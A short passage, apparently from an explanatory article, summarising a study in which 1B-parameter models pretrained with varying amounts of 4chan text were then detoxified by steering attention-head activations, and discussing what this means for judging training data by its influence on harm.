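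They then pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts, which made up zero to 25% of the data. More 4chan text made the models more toxic, as expected. But simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately from the activations of the model trained with 25% 4chan text than from those of the model trained with none.

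Next, Li and colleagues corrected the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads, small parts of the network, away from toxicity as the models wrote. Afterward, models pretrained with some forum text were less toxic than the model pretrained on clean text alone, but toxicity rose again with too much forum text. The corrected models also kept more of their general ability than models treated with other methods, including fine-tuning and preference training.

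Whether the forum posts are harmful therefore depends on when we measure the harm. Influence scores computed for the pretrained model's toxicity would probably lead us to remove the posts, while scores computed for toxicity after the correction might lead us to keep some. The evidence comes from small models, one unusually toxic source and two training runs per mixture. The benefit also depends on developers applying the correction, since anyone who used the pretrained model directly would get only the added toxicity.
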